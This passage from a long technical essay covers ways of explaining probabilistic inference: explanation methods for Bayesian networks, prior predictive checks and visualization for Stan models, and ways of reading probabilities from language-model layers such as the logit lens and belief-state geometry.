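The user then sees the network with the supporting paths highlighted and the conflicting ones shaded, or a description in words. This explains more than the balance sheet because it shows both which evidence mattered and how it affected the result, and it works in networks with many paths. Šutovský reports that such explanations improved users' decisions in a trial by Suermondt and Cooper. The main weakness is the amount of computation, which Lacave and Díez note grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows as well.

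Later programs were faster but less thorough. BANTER, a medical training tool, scores each finding by how far it would move the prior on its own, which ignores everything else known about the patient. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) say this shortcut is sometimes misleading. Their method returns to removing findings from the full evidence, but only one at a time. They say they want a good explanation quickly, not necessarily the most complete one. They designed the method for emergency doctors, who have no time to set thresholds.

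Their explanations have three levels. In their example, a network predicts that an injured patient is 8.7 times more likely than the average trauma patient to develop a bleeding disorder. The first level lists the important findings for and against the prediction, such as blood in the chest (for) and the absence of a pelvic fracture (against). The second lists the unobserved conditions through which the findings affected the prediction, here tissue injury and the blood supply to the tissues. The third shows how each finding affected those conditions. A doctor can stop reading after any level. But if either of two findings could support a prediction without the other, as with smoking and pollution, both could still score low at the first level.

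Kyrimi and colleagues also replace cross-entropy with another distance between distributions, because cross-entropy is undefined when its denominator is zero. This is a minor flaw in the formula above. A state ruled out by some of the evidence is still ruled out when more evidence is added, so the numerator is zero whenever the denominator is, and by convention such terms count as zero.

### Signs along the arrows

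By contrast, Henrion and Druzdzel explain inferences without numbers. Their qualitative propagation traces a finding through the network to determine only whether it makes each node more probable (+), less probable (−) or neither (0). Arrows get their signs by the same rule that Elvira uses for its colours. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its steps, so two negative steps together have a positive effect.

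For Harry, who has sneezed and seen the paw-prints, the program explains the effect of the bark in four steps:

1. Barking is evidence for a dog (+).
2. A dog helps to explain the paw-prints, which weakens the evidence for a cat (−).
3. With a cat less probable, an allergy is less probable (the arrow is +, so the decrease carries over).
4. With an allergy less able to explain the sneezing, a cold is more probable (−, which reverses the decrease).

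The path has two pluses and two minuses, so the bark makes a cold more probable. This reasoning is correct, and it is almost exactly what people said when thinking aloud. With the paper's probabilities, the chance of a cold is 52 percent after the sneeze, falls to 27 percent after the paw-prints and rises to about 45 percent after the bark. The explanation shows how a bark could be relevant to a cold, which a list of weights would not.

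Two positive influences on a node give a positive total, but when one is positive and the other negative, the total depends on which is stronger. The method discards the strengths, so it marks the result "unknown". For example, when a patient has a positive X-ray and no shortness of breath, the X-ray gives cancer a plus and the easy breathing gives it a minus. The result is "unknown", even though the X-ray's 2.17 bits clearly outweigh the 1.00 bit from the breathing. Every node that depends on an unknown sign becomes unknown as well.

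Henrion and Druzdzel restricted their method to networks with two-state nodes and only one path between any two nodes, where a single finding cannot have conflicting effects on another node. Real networks usually have several paths, and real patients have several findings, so the result is often unknown, which Lacave and Díez name as a main drawback. They describe two solutions by Silja Renooij and co-authors. One labels each influence as strong or weak and lets the strong ones override the weak, which would give the right answer for the X-ray. The other narrows the problem down to the node where the conflict arises and reports which influences would have to be stronger for the result to be positive or negative, but it doesn't determine which result is correct.

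Signs also fail to distinguish trivial effects from important ones. Learning that a patient with a positive X-ray lives in an area of high pollution barely lowers the probability that the patient smokes, but qualitative propagation would give this change a minus, the same sign as for the fall from 52 to 27 percent when Harry saw the paw-prints.

### The most probable story and the most relevant one

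Henrion and Druzdzel's subjects, thinking aloud, more often compared whole stories than followed signs from step to step. In one story Harry has a cold and there is no cat, and in another he has no cold but is allergic to a cat that is there. The researchers based a second kind of explanation on such comparisons. Before Harry sees the paw-prints, their program gives the first story a probability of 0.47 and the second 0.48, and explains that they are about equally probable because one involves an improbable cold and the other an improbable cat. A user can understand this immediately because the two stories cover almost all the probability. But the number of possible stories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain nodes, and a short list can't represent the probability when it is spread over thousands of stories.

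In its most extreme form, this approach produces the most probable explanation, which is the most probable combination of states for all the unobserved nodes. This describes what is going on rather than why a probability changed. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, object that it has to give a state to every unobserved node, relevant or not, and show that it can depend on how finely the modeller divides the states.

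Their example is a Mr. Smith, who usually goes hiking if he is healthy and stays at home if he is not. He survives his holiday. If "hiking" is one state, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, at 76 percent. If the modeller splits hiking into 100 equally likely trails, changing nothing else about Mr. Smith, each healthy hike has a probability of less than 1 percent, and the most probable explanation is that he was ill and stayed at home, at 15 percent.

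Yuan and his co-authors propose a different criterion. Their most relevant explanation can mention as few nodes as it likes, and it maximizes the generalized Bayes factor

GBF(x ; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

where x is a candidate explanation and "not x" covers every alternative to it. This is the ratio inside the weight of evidence, applied to combinations of states. It rewards explanations that the evidence has made more probable than they were, instead of those that were probable all along.

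The two criteria give opposite answers for a patient with a positive X-ray and no other findings. The most probable explanation, as before, is a false alarm. Its Bayes factor is 0.93, which is below 1 and so means that the X-ray made this combination less probable. The most relevant explanation is "cancer", with a factor of 4.5. Adding "smoker" lowers the factor to 4.47, so the method leaves it out without needing a threshold. But the probability of cancer is still only 5 percent, so a doctor who read this explanation as a diagnosis would be wrong 19 times out of 20. The display should therefore show the posterior probability beside the explanation.

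*Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) tested which of these people regard as the better explanation, and also tested two methods that build an explanation one variable at a time. The explanation tree adds whichever variable is most informative about the remaining unknowns, while the causal explanation tree adds the one with the most causal influence on the fact to be explained. Participants recruited online read stories about alien diseases or the ecology of lakes. Each story had the underlying structure of either a disease that depends on a genetic risk and a vaccine, or a circuit in which current flows if gate A fails or if gate B fails together with C or D.

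In the first experiment, 109 people wrote down the best explanation of what they had observed, and the researchers correlated each answer's popularity with its rank under each method. In the second, 165 people rated explanations supplied by the researchers, who scored each method on how well its ranking matched people's ratings.

| Method | Correlation, disease | Correlation, circuit | Points, disease (maximum 3.5) | Points, circuit (maximum 7) |
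|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | 0.32 | −0.06 | 2.64 | 5.26 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.83 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| Explanation tree | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.93 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 5.60 |

The most relevant explanation and the causal explanation tree did better than the other methods every time. Pacer and colleagues conclude that maximizing posterior probability describes human explanation poorly. The table supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the two leading methods describe human explanation well. A random ranking would earn about 2.5 points for the disease and 4.8 for the circuit, so even the best method covers only a third to a half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. For the circuit, neither of the two leading correlations was statistically significant by the usual standard.

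People also disagreed with each other about the circuit. 43 percent blamed B and C together and 40 percent blamed A, so any method that names one best explanation would have contradicted more than half of them. Agreeing with people also doesn't make a method right, and it is not obvious that software should copy a preference for B and C together, which was slightly less probable than A and more complicated.

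### Support graphs and factor arguments

Lawyers and doctors often want an argument rather than a score or a story. In such an argument, findings support an intermediate conclusion, which in turn supports the final one. Researchers on legal reasoning have developed ways to extract these arguments from a Bayesian network. One method, by Timmer and colleagues, uses a support graph, which connects the evidence to the target through inference steps. Each step has one or more premises and a conclusion, for example "the patient smokes and lives in a highly polluted area, therefore cancer is more likely". The user can follow the reasoning and challenge any step.

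Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, objects that a support graph doesn't separate the effects of the premises within a step. The user learns that smoking and pollution together support cancer, but not whether one of them does all the work, or whether they would count for as much apart. His alternative, the factor argument, is also a route from findings to target, but one with a calculated effect at every step. The effect of a table φ on a node Y is

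effect on Y = (Σ φ × what is known about the premises) / (Σ φ)

where both sums run over all the nodes in the table except Y. The division is there to remove whatever the table would imply without any evidence. If several steps lead to the same node, the method multiplies their effects. The strength of the whole argument is the natural logarithm of the odds it implies for the target.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ASIA, a textbook network of eight nodes about a chest clinic. The patient has an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis. The X-ray is strong evidence for the node "tuberculosis or cancer", and because the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, that node is strong evidence for lung cancer. Sevilla's earlier paper gives the strength of this argument as 2.98, or odds of about 20 to 1.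 The two findings belong in one argument because ruling out tuberculosis points to cancer only if something else suggests that the patient has one or the other.

The program has to recognize such cases by itself. It treats two arguments as independent if the product of their separate effects equals their combined effect. In the paper's example of dependence, a node C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and A and B each have a probability of one half. Learning that A is true multiplies the odds of C by 3, and so does learning that B is true. If the arguments were independent, learning both would multiply the odds by 9. But learning both makes C certain, so the user has to see them as one argument.

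Exact independence is rare, so the program accepts a difference up to a threshold, measured in log-odds. In the lung cancer network, the formula gives smoking alone a factor of 1.61 on the odds of cancer and high pollution alone a factor of 1.40. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 2.25. They actually multiply them by 2.03, a difference of 0.10 in log-odds. Sevilla uses a threshold of 0.5 in one example and 0.03 in another. The user would get two separate arguments at 0.5 and a single joint argument at 0.03.

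The full algorithm first lists every path from a finding to the target that doesn't run through the same node twice. It then tries combinations of paths. If it can split a combination into parts whose effects multiply to nearly the combined effect, it treats the parts as separate arguments. Otherwise, it keeps the combination whole. It then discards any argument contained in a larger one, sorts the rest by strength, and turns the strongest into sentences. The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of nodes, and the number of combinations exponentially with the number of paths. Sevilla and colleagues found the method practical only for networks of around 20 nodes, even when they limited combinations to at most two paths.

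This is the only one of these methods that is designed to tell the user which findings belong together, and users rated its explanations as easier to understand than those of Kyrimi and colleagues. Its weak point is accuracy. Sevilla and colleagues call the formula for the effect of a step "purely heuristic". In the lung cancer network, being a smoker in high pollution multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.47, but the formula gives 2.03. It adds up the lines of the cancer table as if all four types of patient were equally common, when 63 percent of patients are non-smokers in clean air. Anyone who relied on the joint argument would put this patient's risk at 2.3 percent instead of 5.0.

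Sevilla and colleagues tested the arguments on seven networks. For randomly chosen findings and targets, they combined the arguments into a probability and compared it with the result of a standard inference algorithm. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, but the two methods ranked the cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. In the earlier paper, the arguments were compared with a method that ignored the evidence and always gave the prior, using ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 nodes. The median error in log-odds was about the same for both, at 1.63 with the arguments and 1.62 with the prior. The average error in probability was much lower with the arguments, at 9 percentage points against 22.

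Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore also applies to factor arguments, though not to the balance sheet, whose entries add up exactly to the posterior. When the software can calculate the exact posterior, a user can at least compare it with the combined result of the factor arguments to see how far off the explanation is in that case.

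## The view that priors should be judged by the data they predict

To explain a single inference, people take the model's numbers as given and show how they led to the answer. The statisticians who want to judge priors by simulating data worry more about the numbers themselves.

### Models written as programs

People who hold this view usually have in mind models written as programs, in a language such as Stan or with the Python library PyMC. The user writes down the assumptions and the software does the inference. In *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025) write that this approach, called probabilistic programming, has opened Bayesian methods to practitioners in many fields but is notoriously difficult.

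Here is a small Stan program that estimates how often patients respond to a treatment:

```
data {
  int<lower=0> N;
  array[N] int<lower=0, upper=1> y;
}
parameters {
  real alpha;
}
model {
  alpha ~ normal(0, 10);
  y ~ bernoulli_logit(alpha);
}
```

The data are the number of patients and whether each responded. The parameter alpha is the log odds of a response, so the response rate is θ = e^α / (1 + e^α). An alpha of 0 means a rate of 50 percent, 2.2 means 90 percent and −4.6 means 1 percent. The first line of the model block gives alpha a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The second line is the likelihood, the probability of the data for any given alpha. The model is the simplest case of logistic regression, with only an intercept.

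Alpha can be any number, so its prior is a curve rather than a row in a table. Stan usually approximates the posterior by drawing a few thousand random samples from it. If alpha is above 0 in 3,000 of 4,000 samples, the probability that more than half of all patients would respond is about 75 percent.

A program can also use a prior that nobody stated. If the line for alpha were missing, the program would still run. Stan's *Regression Models* explains that a parameter without a stated prior gets an improper prior, which is flat over all possible values and doesn't add up to 1. A reader has to notice the missing line, much as a critic of a Bayesian network has to notice a missing arrow.

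### Why a prior is hard to judge alone

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that every prior is an approximation, and that the likelihood and the data determine which of its errors matter. They are responding to the usual view that a prior expresses what someone knows before the measurement, so it shouldn't depend on how the measurement works.

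They mention an experiment with 75 trials. If 40 succeed, almost any prior will do. The prior in the Stan program above and a uniform prior on the success rate both give an estimate of 53 percent. If all 75 succeed, the median estimate of the failure rate is one in 110 with the uniform prior, and about one in 24,000 with the program's prior. Nobody can learn from 75 trials that failures happen once in 24,000, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior.

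Their main example is a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive respondents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The answer depends on the prior for the true difference:

| Prior for the difference | Estimated difference (points) | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
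|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 | 99.2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 | 64% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 | 53% |

Under the uniform prior, which looks neutral, a difference of 20 percentage points is as plausible as one of 0.2. Yet the share of girls at birth is stable at about 48.5 percent, and known differences between large groups are around half a point or less. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt note that the same prior would work fine if the real effect were 5 points or more, because 3,000 people are enough to measure an effect of that size. A plot of the prior would look the same whether it was harmless or disastrous.

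Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt think the prior often still matters in practice when there are a lot of data, contrary to what some people expect. Their reason is that researchers with more data tend to ask finer questions and build more complex models.

### A vague prior that is not vague

The treatment program shows that the plot of a prior can mislead. Its prior, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, is wide and low, so it looks uninformative. The peak is at 0, which corresponds to a response rate of 50 percent, so a reader might wrongly conclude that moderate rates are the most likely.

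Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, give the formula for the prior that this implies for the response rate θ:

π(θ) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−[ln(θ / (1 − θ))]² / 2σ²) × 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

where σ is the standard deviation, here 10, and the π under the root is the usual constant. The last factor does the damage. Moving alpha from 0 to 4.6 takes the rate from 50 to 99 percent, and every value above 4.6 has to fit into the last percentage point. With σ = 10, a great deal of the curve lies out there:

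| Response rate | Prior probability with Normal(0, 10) on alpha | Prior probability with a uniform prior on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% or above 99% | 65% | 2% |
| Between 10% and 90% | 17% | 80% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 3% | 20% |

The "vague" prior therefore expresses a strong opinion that the treatment works for nearly everybody or nearly nobody. Newman and colleagues call this U-shaped distribution a bathtub.

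Someone who didn't know the formula could find the problem with a prior predictive check, which simulates data from the model before fitting it:

1. Draw a value of alpha from its prior.
2. Convert it into a response rate and simulate the responses of, say, 100 patients.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and plot the number of responders in each simulated trial.

In about 61 percent of the simulated trials, either all 100 patients respond or none do. With a uniform prior on the rate, this would happen in 2 percent of trials. A doctor can quickly reject the first set of trials without knowing what log odds are.

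The remedy is a narrower prior. According to Newman and colleagues, a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 1.8 makes the implied prior on the rate nearly uniform. Readers can also misread a written prior because notation varies. The second number in normal(0, 10) is the standard deviation in Stan, but the variance in Newman and colleagues' notation. If 10 were the variance, the prior would put 15 percent of the probability on extreme rates instead of 65 percent.

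### Checking several priors at once

This example has only one prior, so a good statistician could do without the simulation. That gets harder when several priors act together. Suppose the program also includes 15 yes-or-no risk factors, and the intercept and each coefficient have a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The prior probability of a response rate below 1 or above 99 percent is about four in a million for a patient with no risk factors, but 25 percent for a patient with all 15. Plotting the 16 priors separately would not reveal this, because every plot would show the same unremarkable curve.

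In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the effect by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of three models, with 2, 4 and 15 such factors. As the number of factors grows, the average outcomes of the simulated datasets cluster closer to 0 and 1. To prevent this, modellers have to narrow every prior when they add a variable. For variables on a standard scale, the rule Newman and colleagues derive would reduce the standard deviation from 1.8 with no variables to 0.45 with 15.

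Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, describe a routine in which analysts use plots at every stage. The analysts first plot the real data to choose candidate models, then plot simulated data to check the priors. After fitting, they use plots to check whether the sampling has failed and to compare the real data with new data simulated from the posterior.

Their example is a model that estimates the concentration of fine-particle air pollution in a city from satellite readings, using 2,980 monitors on the ground. They start with wide priors of a type that people sometimes recommend as vague, and call the resulting data completely impossible. The logarithmic scale hides how extreme the concentrations are. For a city with a satellite estimate of 20 micrograms per cubic metre, about one simulated value in five would make the particles in a cubic metre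 of air weigh more than a cubic metre of water, even before including regional differences, which make the values more extreme.

Gabry and colleagues then choose priors centred on the assumption that the satellite estimates are roughly right. They recommend looking through a "flip book" of simulated datasets, which should include some that are extreme but plausible and none that are completely implausible. Their new priors still occasionally produce values above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre. They concede that this is very high but accept the priors anyway, so their rule against completely implausible datasets is less strict than it sounds.

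*Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) makes a similar judgement about an outbreak at a boarding school with 763 students. In its simulations, the number of students in bed sometimes exceeds 763, but it concludes that the priors are adequate. This seems reasonable, because the problem comes at least partly from the likelihood, which describes the daily count with a distribution that has no upper limit. Even perfect priors could therefore put too many students in bed. A prior predictive check tests the priors and the likelihood together, so the modeller has to work out which of them caused a problem.

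Simulation isn't always necessary. In *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter of Stan's manual, a standard "uninformative" prior for football teams leads to simulated matches won by thousands of goals. The chapter points out that the parameter is the expected number of goals, so one could have inspected the prior directly. Its mean is 50,000 goals per match. Prior predictive checks are more useful when a parameter has no such everyday meaning. Statisticians seem to be adopting them. In *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a blog post about a new textbook, the writers say they are doing a lot more prior predictive checking.

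### Five displays of one model

The question remains how to show such a model to a person who needs to use it. Suppose that a haulage company has measured a driver's reaction time, in milliseconds, on ten consecutive days with too little sleep. A simple model is

reaction time on day d ~ Normal(a + b × d, s)

with a ~ Normal(300, 100), b ~ Normal(10, 20) and a half-normal prior with scale 50 for s. Here a is the reaction time on day 0, b is the daily change and s is the random variation. The equations contain every assumption, but few readers would see from them that the model gives a 31 percent chance that the driver becomes faster without sleep, or that about 3 percent of simulated reaction times on the last day are negative.

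A plain graph has a node for each of a, b and s, with arrows to the reaction time. It shows which variables depend on which, but not that the relationship is a straight line. A Kruschke diagram, a format from the psychologist John Kruschke's textbook, adds a small picture of each parameter's type of distribution. The pictures show that a has a bell-shaped prior and that s has a prior shaped like half a bell, but they are standard icons, so a prior ten times as wide would look the same. Neither diagram shows the posterior.

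A pair plot is a grid of scatterplots, one for each pair of parameters, in which each dot is one sample. In the prior, a and b are independent, and the dots form a round or oval cloud with no tilt. After ten days of data, numbered 0 to 9, the dots form a narrow downward slope with a correlation of about −0.84, provided that the data outweigh the priors. This is another example of explaining away. Both parameters affect the observed reaction times, so if the driver started out slower, the daily change must be smaller to produce the same data. The two diagrams don't show how strong this effect is.

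But users can learn little about drivers from the pattern, and would be mistaken to treat the slope as a finding about sleep. If the modeller numbered the days from the middle of the period, a would be the reaction time halfway through and the correlation would practically disappear, although the predictions would be the same.

The Interactive Probabilistic Models Explorer, a research tool, shows each parameter's distribution as a curve inside its node in the graph, with separate tabs for prior and posterior. The user draws a box around part of one curve, and the program redraws the other curves using only the samples in that range. If the user keeps the highest tenth of the values for b, 400 of 4,000 samples remain, and the average of a falls by about 1.5 standard deviations. This requires no formula and works for any model with samples.

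The tool's developers imagine a manager choosing between two drivers for an urgent six-day trip. One driver has lower but more uncertain predicted reaction times. To see a bad case, the manager restricts the average daily change across all drivers to high values, and finds that this driver still looks better. Asking which driver would do better in a bad case is more natural than asking about the model's parameters. In a later experiment by the developers, interaction helped people most with unfamiliar types of model.

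### Patterns that are not there

Every restriction discards samples, and patterns are more likely to appear by chance when few remain. If two parameters are independent and 4,000 independent samples remain, their correlation in the plot will rarely be further from zero than 0.03. With 40 samples, it will be further from zero than 0.31 about one time in twenty. Ten independent parameters form 45 pairs, so a user who narrowed 4,000 samples down to 40 could expect about two such false patterns. The risk is greater in practice because successive samples from Stan usually resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. The explorer's developers acknowledge that it also works poorly when a combination of restrictions leaves hardly any samples.

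Smooth curves can mislead even with plenty of samples. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that a plot used for checking is itself a kind of model fitted to data, with assumptions that may be false. For the bathtub prior, a common rule for smoothing 4,000 samples would blur each response rate by about 8 percentage points. The two spikes at the ends would become broad humps, partly below 0 and above 100 percent, hiding the fact that most of the probability is in the outermost percentage point, which a histogram with narrow bars would show.

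### From imagined data to priors

If people find it easier to judge data than parameters, they could also start from data. *PriorWeaver* describes a program that lets them do this. With many older elicitation tools, such as SHELF and MATCH, an expert judges the parameters directly, for instance by placing chips on a grid to show which values are more likely. PreliZ, from 2023, adds prior predictive checks. The method in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) goes further. The expert gives only the probabilities of observable outcomes, and the method searches for the prior that fits them.

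In the program that Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2026), in *PriorWeaver*, built, users state no probabilities at all. They invent an example dataset. Somebody studying income could add people of various ages to one histogram and various incomes to another, and then connect the values into complete persons, such as a young graduate with a modest salary. The program turns these persons into priors:

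1. It discards incomplete persons.
2. It creates 100 new datasets by drawing 50 persons at random each time, with repeats allowed.
3. It fits the user's model to each dataset, which gives 100 estimates of every parameter.
4. It fits a standard distribution, such as a normal or gamma, to each parameter's estimates and uses that as the prior.

The user then sees incomes simulated from these priors. If some are negative, the user can add poor people with positive incomes and try again.

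Xiao and colleagues tested this on 17 people who knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. Each person set priors for two models, one predicting exam scores and the other body weight. They used PriorWeaver for one and a tool for placing chips on a grid for the other, and both tools included prior predictive checks. With the grid, 15 of the 17 struggled to express what they knew, and ten mostly guessed and adjusted. One participant saw that the model predicted scores above 100 but didn't know how to stop it. With PriorWeaver, people rated their final priors as closer to their knowledge, and most of the predicted scores fell between 20 and 100. They spent about the same time on each tool but needed more rounds with the grid.

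This is evidence that a predictive check alone can leave beginners stuck, because it shows that something is wrong but not what to change. The study doesn't show that the priors were good, because it recorded people's opinions and the predictions before fitting but didn't test whether the priors led to better conclusions from real data. That test would have been possible, since both tasks came from public datasets.

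The conversion also contains assumptions that users don't see. Because the program always draws 50 people, the prior carries about as much information as 50 real cases, whether the user is an expert or guessing. If it drew 200, the priors would be half as wide. The program also fits each parameter separately, so it loses any correlation between them, such as the one between a and b in the driver model. When it simulates data, it draws age and education independently, even if the user has connected them. Some of the strange incomes that users try to correct may come from these steps and not from their beliefs. One participant reasonably asked for more insight into how the program produced the priors.

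### How much the answer depends on the prior

Checking a prior before fitting the model shows what the prior implies, but not how much it contributed to a particular answer. To find out, an analyst can try a different prior and see whether the answer changes, as in the table about beautiful parents. This comparison is the closest equivalent to the first line of an evidence balance sheet, which shows the prior odds.

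Refitting a large model many times is slow, so newer tools reuse the samples from one fit. One method, power-scaling, raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and reweights the existing samples to match. Squaring the prior is a larger change that makes the effect easier to see. In the study of parents, squaring the prior that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points would cut the estimated difference from 0.18 to 0.09 points, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. In the experiment with 40 successes in 75 trials, squaring the prior leaves the estimate at 53 percent.

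The Interactive Probabilistic Models Explorer can similarly show the effect of a narrower prior without refitting the model. When a user restricts a parameter to a range, the remaining samples are the ones that a prior confined to that range would have allowed. The program can't show the effect of a wider prior this way, because it has no samples from values that the original prior ruled out.

*Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity to the prior from what its own display shows, which is how uncertainty in one quantity depends on uncertainty in the others. In the driver model, learning the exact daily change *b* would remove 71 percent of the variance in *a*. The company can use this result to decide what to measure next, and sensitivity to the prior to decide which assumption to debate.

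Sometimes the results are sensitive to how the model is written rather than to the shape of the prior. Newman and colleagues cite a 2020 study of animal surveys by Lele, who estimated the probability that a surveyed site is occupied even though nobody saw an animal there. With about 30 observations, two mathematically equivalent versions of the model gave 0.30 and 0.67, because a prior that looks neutral in one version isn't neutral in the other.

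### Plausible data from implausible parameters

One objection to this view is that a prior can predict plausible data and still be wrong about the parameters. Newman and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of priors on the coefficients lead to the same prior on the response rate. *Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models* (2023) makes a related point about models with several layers, where checking the predicted data can't show which layer has the bad prior.

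The study of parents shows how serious this can be. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 points for the true difference gives a 62 percent probability to differences of more than 1 point, which Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt consider out of the question. But nobody would notice anything odd about the simulated survey results, because a survey of this size already has a standard error of 3.3 points. The results have a standard deviation of 3.9 points under this prior, compared with 3.3 under the strictest prior in the table. Yet after the real survey, the estimated difference would be 2.1 points instead of 0.007.

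One reply is to simulate different data. About four million children are born in the United States each year. If the analyst used the same prior to simulate a comparison between two halves of these births, the simulation would often produce gaps of several points, which anyone who knows birth statistics would find implausible. The original check failed because the survey was too noisy to reveal the bad prior. So analysts should simulate the kind of data that experts know well, even if they plan to collect a different kind. They should also check subgroups, since errors in two coefficients can cancel for most patients but be obvious for the rest.

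This reply works only if some realistic dataset would be informative about the parameter. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt themselves point out that in a Gaussian process, a common model for curves, a large variance with long-range correlation can look the same as a small variance with short-range correlation, however densely one measures a fixed interval. The prior for one parameter then continues to influence the posterior for the other. Anyone who wants to know either parameter has to defend its prior with arguments about the parameter itself.

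## The view that trained neural networks hold readable probabilities

Prior predictive checks only work if somebody has written down a prior, and nobody does that for a neural network. The developers choose an architecture, fill it with random numbers called weights, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the network predicts its training data well. A language model trained on medical texts might give sensible answers about smokers with positive X-rays, but none of its weights is labelled "smoking", and it has no table of probabilities where a chest physician could find a value such as 0.03 and dispute it.

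For every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, the network computes a list of numbers called activations, and each layer adds to their values. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Software can print all of them at every layer, but people can't interpret them just by reading them. Those who think such networks hold readable probabilities have to explain where those probabilities are and how to extract them.

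### The probabilities in the output

A language model openly displays one set of probabilities, because its output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes the last step of the calculation:

P(next token) = softmax(W × LN(h))

Here h is the list of activations after the final layer, and LN rescales it to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W turns the list into one score for each token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

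One way to test such numbers is to check their calibration. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated on open-ended questions, even when the probability is for an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. But companies usually train their models further to follow instructions, and this worsens the calibration of the versions that most people use. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after such training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions into the usual chat format added another 2.7 points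 to the error.

If a user asks a model whether a patient has cancer and it gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent, the user can see that posterior but nothing that led to it, even if the output is well calibrated.

### Readouts from intermediate layers

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, is a simple way to inspect earlier layers. It applies the formula above to the activations of an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the final one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The token C, which would continue the pattern, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and climb to first place at layer 12. Software usually shows the results as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each position in the text. According to *PatchLens* (2026), each cell contains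 the most probable token and one number, such as its probability.

The unembedding matrix fits the activations of the final layer, though, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) therefore uses the tuned lens, which first translates the activations of layer l:

P(next token, read at layer l) = softmax(W × LN(A × h + b))

An algorithm learns a separate matrix A and list b for each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output. This makes early layers easier to read, but it changes what the display means. A tuned lens shows how well one could guess the final output from a given layer, which may be more than the network has computed by then. In the early layers, the best guesses are mostly very common tokens.

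*PatchLens* warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. This is to be expected, because much of what helps to predict a text is not a word. For example, someone reading a letter may gradually become convinced that it is sarcastic, which affects what they expect next. To find probabilities of this sort in a network, one has to look for a distribution over something other than tokens.

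### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) treat a text as the output of a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states. At each step, the model emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one. An observer sees only the tokens. Each token x has a transition matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

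An observer who knows these matrices can maintain a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. (Nothing here depends on whether a network can believe things in the ordinary sense.) After each token, the observer updates it:

new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T(x))

This is Bayes' theorem again. The old belief is the prior, the token is the finding, and the new belief is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next token.

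The paper's simplest example is the Zero-One-Random process, which produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and starts again. It has three hidden states:

| Hidden state | Emits 0 | Emits 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | always, then moves to One | never |
| One | never | always, then moves to Random |
| Random | half the time, then moves to Zero | half the time, then moves to Zero |

An observer who starts watching at an arbitrary moment should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. If the process was in Zero, it was certain to emit a 0 and is now in One, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to One. If it was in Random, it had a 50 percent chance of emitting a 0 and is now in Zero, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to Zero. It can't have been in One. Dividing these contributions by their total, 1/2, gives new probabilities of 1/3 for Zero, 2/3 for One and 0 for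 Random.

If the next token is a 1, the process must have been in One and is now in Random. Two tokens were enough for certainty. After a 1 and then a 0, on the other hand, Zero and One are equally probable. These beliefs are quite different, but they lead to the same prediction for the next token:

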